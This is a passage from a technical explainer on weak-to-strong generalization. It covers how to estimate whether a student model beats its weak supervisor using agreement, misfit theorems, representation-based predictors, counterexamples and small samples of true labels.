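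Before the search begins, a researcher can **hold out some error patterns**, for example by setting aside a supervisor that is always wrong about the longest questions, or one whose answer appears in the prompt. A method that only removes random errors will do badly with these supervisors, even if its PGR was high during the search.

**Researchers should keep one measure that never influences a choice.** E is a good candidate, but it needs fresh questions, because S partly consists of E, and choosing the highest S on a set of questions therefore favours students that were lucky on the supervisor's errors in that set. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how to measure this kind of luck by choosing the best version of a model on half of the questions, then comparing its advantage on that half with its advantage on the other. The researcher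 should fix the method before calculating E on the fresh questions, and report how many methods the search tried. If the researcher then uses E to choose which of two finalists to publish, E has become a selection score too, and the winner needs another set of fresh questions.

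## What can be estimated when true labels are missing or few

PGR, R and E all require true labels, which nobody has for questions that people can't judge. Agreement, G, requires only the supervisor's answers and the student's, so a researcher can still calculate it.

On yes-or-no questions, agreement limits how far the student's accuracy can be from its supervisor's. Let p be the share of their disagreements in which the student is right. Then

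$$S - W = (1 - G)(2p - 1)$$

In the first 1,000-question example, the two models disagreed on 180 questions and the student was right on 140 of them, so p was 0.78 and the gain was 10 points. Without the true labels, we would know only that the gain was between −18 and +18 points. A more precise estimate requires a reason to think the student is usually right when the two differ.

### A theorem that turns disagreement into improvement

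Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found conditions under which disagreement guarantees improvement. Their models predict numbers, such as how soluble a molecule is, instead of answering yes or no. Write f for the true value, w for the supervisor's prediction and s for the student's. The misfit is the mean squared difference between s and w, which anyone can calculate without true labels. The theorem is that the student's gain is at least as large as the misfit:

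$$\text{mean}\left[(w - f)^2\right] - \text{mean}\left[(s - f)^2\right] \;\geq\; \text{mean}\left[(s - w)^2\right]$$

The proof needs four conditions:

- The measure of error is the mean squared difference.
- The functions the student can learn form a convex set, so any weighted average of two of them is also one of them. This holds when training adjusts only a final linear layer on top of a frozen model.
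- The true function is in that set, a condition called realizability.
- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the supervisor's labels over all possible inputs, not just over a finite sample.

There is no condition on the supervisor, which can be wrong in any way at all.

The argument treats each function as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the mean squared difference between their functions. The functions the student can learn form a convex region that contains the truth but usually not the supervisor. Training puts the student at the point in this region nearest the supervisor. In the triangle formed by the supervisor, the student and the truth, the angle at the student must therefore be at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a short step from the student towards the truth would end closer to the supervisor. Because the region is convex,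 that step would stay inside it, so the student would not have been at the nearest point.

In a triangle with an angle of 90 degrees or more, the square of the side opposite that angle is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides, so the supervisor's squared error is at least the student's squared error plus the misfit. If the student trains only a linear layer, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the gain equals the misfit.

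The gain comes only from supervisor errors that the student can't reproduce, so even a guaranteed gain wouldn't be evidence that the student is a direct translator.

Charikar and colleagues also proved a weaker version for more realistic students. If the best function available to the student has a mean squared error of ε against the truth, and the student is trained on n labels, the guarantee is weakened by one term that grows with √ε and another that shrinks in proportion to the fourth root of n. Halving the second term therefore takes 16 times as many labels.

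### How well misfit predicted the gain

In simulations, Charikar and colleagues generated the true values with a random five-layer network, then had a two-layer network supervise an eight-layer one on 100 new tasks. On each task, the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. The two stayed close even when the researchers added a step that made the student's set of functions non-convex, so the theorem's result may hold beyond the convex case that its proof covers.

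They then used MolBERT, a model pretrained on molecules, as the student of eight much smaller models to predict physical properties of molecules from three datasets. The theorem suggests choosing, from the eight resulting students, the one for which the supervisor's error minus the misfit is smallest, since this difference is an upper bound on the student's own error. Some true labels are still needed to measure the supervisor's error.

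| Dataset | Upper bound for the chosen student | Its actual error | Lowest error of any student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 0.90 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| ESOL | −0.89 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| FreeSolv | −0.16 | 5.00 | 3.84 |

The rule ranked students fairly well, picking the best on two datasets and the fourth best on FreeSolv. It failed as a guarantee because the supposed upper bounds on all three students' errors were negative, and a squared error can't be below zero. The errors also exceeded the bounds in the average results for all 24 combinations of supervisor and dataset, so the misfit overstated the gain every time. Charikar and colleagues attribute the negative bounds to the error terms in the weaker version of the theorem, which were evidently not small.

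A more serious failure occurred when the two networks in the simulation swapped roles, so that the eight-layer network supervised the two-layer one. The misfit was then about equal to the accuracy the student *lost* compared with its supervisor. This is expected, because the supervisor's labels were nearly perfect and any departure from them was a mistake. But the misfit also matched a loss when the networks were in their usual roles and pretraining data were scarce. The eight-layer network had learned worse representations than the two-layer one, so its disagreements with its supervisor were mostly errors. A researcher who assumed that the larger model was stronger would have mistaken this loss in accuracy for a gain of the same size.

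### Classification and weaker assumptions

Most weak-to-strong experiments involve classification, which the original theorem doesn't cover. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to Bregman divergences, a family of losses that includes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is closely related to the usual training loss for classifiers. The triangle argument still works, but KL divergence depends on the order of its two inputs, and the student has to minimize it in the opposite order from normal training. The student also has to be a weighted average of many simple classifiers, and the result includes an error term that shrinks as their number grows.

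The result is about loss rather than accuracy, so the improvement it guarantees may not increase S. For example, a model that raises its probability for a true statement from 0.1 to 0.4 has a lower loss but still gives the wrong answer.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested this on four text datasets, with GPT-2 supervising three larger versions of GPT-2. Larger students had larger misfits and lower losses, as the theory predicts, but the misfit was again consistently larger than the gain. They attribute this mainly to the students being unable to learn the true function, since even students trained on true labels had a substantial loss. When they treated the predictions of the best model trained on true labels as the truth, misfit and gain matched much better. That supports their explanation, but this substitute for the truth can't be trained without true labels.

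A later version drops the assumptions of convexity and realizability. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, average over the randomness of training and show that the expected gain is at least the expected misfit minus a residual, for which they give a formula. With squared error, the residual depends on the student's distance from the truth multiplied by its distance from the average of all the supervisors that could have produced it. Calculating the residual therefore requires the student's true error, which is the unknown we were trying to estimate. Xu and colleagues also note that the average supervisor usually can't be computed directly. Their theorem helps to explain when students outperform their supervisors, but someone without labels still has to assume that the residual is small.

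### Predicting the result from internal representations

Misfit can be measured only after the student has trained. In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) tried to predict a student's performance from the internal representations of the student and its supervisor, without using labels for the task.

Their idea is that a supervisor's errors come mostly from patterns of answers it can't produce, and that the student picks up only those errors it can itself express. For a set of unlabelled inputs, they calculate a matrix P_w that describes the patterns the weak model can produce from the main components of its representations, and a matrix P_s that does the same for the strong model. With I as the identity matrix, the predictor is

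$$\left\lVert P_s\,(I - P_w) \right\rVert$$

The predictor measures the overlap between what the weak model can't learn and what the strong model can. Under the paper's assumptions, multiplying the matrix P_s(I − P_w) by the true labels would give the gap between the student's predictions and the ceiling model's. Because the true labels are missing, the predictor uses the largest gap that labels of a given size could produce. A smaller value should mean a better student.

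Xue and colleagues tested the predictor on eight datasets. They used 150 small transformers to supervise MolBERT, 22 text-embedding models to supervise a stronger one, and 28 language models to supervise Qwen-7B. In all three set-ups, the predictor correlated strongly with the student's test error. The correlation remained strong among smaller supervisors of Qwen-7B, where a supervisor's size did not predict its student's performance well.

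The predictor is useful for choosing a supervisor, but it doesn't estimate S or S − W. The tests show that it can rank supervisors for a fixed student, but a ranking doesn't show whether even the best student beats its supervisor. The predictor also has two settings that determine which components count as main ones and how strongly training limits the model. Someone without labels couldn't check whether they had chosen these settings well.

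A toy example from the same paper shows why misfit and agreement should be measured on questions the student wasn't trained on. The supervisor's mean squared error is 0.4. The student fits the supervisor's labels on its training data almost perfectly, yet its error on new data is only 0.16. It has memorised the supervisor's random errors in a way that hardly affects its answers elsewhere. Misfit is close to zero on the training data, which looks like pure imitation, but on new data it is 0.24, exactly the gap between the supervisor's error and the student's.

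### Identical data, opposite results

All of these results rely on an assumption about how the truth relates to what the student can learn. Li and Cai show with a small example that unlabelled data can't replace that assumption.

Suppose each input consists of three independent variables, u, z and v, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The supervisor predicts 2u + z + v. The student can represent u and z but not v, so its best fit to the supervisor's labels is 2u + z. The mean square of au + bz + cv is a² + b² + c². The student differs from its supervisor by v, so the misfit is 1.

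Now suppose that the truth is either ½u + v or its exact opposite:

| | Truth is ½u + v | Truth is −(½u + v) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor minus truth | 1.5u + z | 2.5u + z + 2v |
| Supervisor's mean squared error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student minus truth | 1.5u + z − v | 2.5u + z + v |
| Student's mean squared error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Student's gain | −1 | +3 |
| Misfit | 1 | 1 |

The inputs, the supervisor's labels and the student's predictions are the same in both columns, so analyzing them can't show which column is the real one. Any rule for guessing whether the student has improved must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two columns. Adding a second supervisor doesn't necessarily help. The second supervisor in the full example predicts −2u + z − v, and its student gains 3 in the first column and loses 1 in the second.

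If trained on true labels, the strong model would have an error of 1 in either case, far below the supervisor's, so a poor choice of strong model doesn't explain the student's failure in the first case.

What differs is whether the part of the labels that the student dropped was correct. For a student of this kind,

$$\text{gain} = \text{misfit} - 2 \cdot \text{mean}\left[f \cdot (w - s)\right]$$

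Here w − s is v. If the truth contains +v, so that the supervisor was right to include it, the last mean is 1 and the gain is 1 − 2 = −1. If the truth contains −v, the mean is −1 and the gain is 1 + 2 = 3. If the truth were just ½u, which the student can represent, the mean would be 0 and the gain would equal the misfit, as in the original theorem.

The assumption can be weakened. If a researcher knows that the part of the truth beyond the student's reach has a root-mean-square size of at most ρ, the gain in this example must be between 1 − 2ρ and 1 + 2ρ, so the student must have improved if ρ is below ½. But ρ has to come from outside knowledge, because the unlabelled data are compatible with any value.

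### What a few true labels add

The missing quantity is a single average, so a sample of true labels can estimate it. The researcher draws inputs at random, gets the true value for each, multiplies it by the difference between the supervisor's prediction and the student's, and averages the products. In the example, the estimate of the gain has a standard error of 1/√n with n exact labels. With 25 labels that is 0.2, small enough to distinguish −1 from +3 easily.

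The number of labels needed depends mainly on how noisy each product is and how far the gain is from zero. Li and Cai show that it grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\text{noise variance}}{(\text{distance of the gain from zero})^2}$$

so a gain half as large takes four times as many labels to confirm. The size of the student's representation doesn't matter, which is encouraging for large models. Testing many combinations of supervisors at once can cost more, but only if they raise different questions. In their simulations, about 100 to 110 labels were enough to judge anywhere from 2 to 256 combinations when the comparisons were duplicates of one another. When the comparisons were independent, the number rose from 175 to 749.

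These results apply to squared error and to students that learn linearly from a fixed representation, and the experiments use only synthetic data. Random sampling can also miss rare flaws, which the formula doesn't show. If a certain kind of flaw appears in one question out of 1,000, a random sample of 200 questions has an 82% chance of not including it.

### Spending 200 checks on disagreements

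For yes-or-no questions, only the disagreements affect S − W, so a researcher can often save labels by checking those alone.

Suppose that the two models have answered 10,000 unlabelled questions and disagree on 1,800 of them, so 1 − G is 0.18. An expert can check 200 answers. The researcher draws 200 of the disagreements at random, and the expert finds that the student was right on 156, or 78%. The estimated gain is

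$$S - W \approx 0.18 \times (2 \times 0.78 - 1) \approx 0.10$$

with a standard error of about 0.011. The 95% interval runs from roughly 8 to 12 points, so the student has almost certainly improved on its supervisor. A random sample of 200 from all 10,000 questions would include only about 36 disagreements, and the standard error would be about 0.025. Getting 200 disagreements that way would take around 1,100 checks.

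The saving comes at the cost of learning nothing about the errors the two models share. The same 200 results are compatible with very different students:

| Share of questions both get wrong | W | S | S − W | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 16% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 30% | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

PGR remains out of reach too, because there is no ceiling model without true labels to train it.

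Imitation also shows up in the errors that student and supervisor share, which checking only their disagreements would miss. In the earlier 10,000-question example, the pure imitator disagrees with its careless rater only on the rater's 3,000 haphazard slips, and it is right on all of them, so all 200 checks would favour it. None of the checks would cover the 1,000 systematic errors it copied, because it agrees with the rater on those questions. The direct translator disagrees with the rater on 4,200 questions and is right on 3,600 of them, or 86%. Both students gain 30 points, but the imitator would look better if they were judged by how often they are right when they disagree with the rater.

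It is therefore better to split the checks between disagreements and agreements. With 100 on each, the standard error of the gain in the 200-check example rises from about 1.1 points to 1.5, but the researcher can also estimate W, S and E. For the pure imitator, about 14 of the 100 checked agreements would be shared errors, all about code with the flaw that the rater doesn't know exists. An expert who read those 14 would have a good chance of noticing the pattern.

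These estimates depend on who checks the disagreements. EleutherAI points out that confirming that a student has generalized well takes a better source of truth than ordinary human supervision. Suppose the checker is careful but has the same blind spot as the rater. The checker would still find the imitator right in every disagreement and credit it with a gain of 30 points. But the checker would mark the translator wrong in all 900 disagreements where it had correctly spotted the unknown flaw. The share of disagreements decided in the translator's favor would fall from 86% to 64%, and its apparent gain would fall from 30 points to 12.
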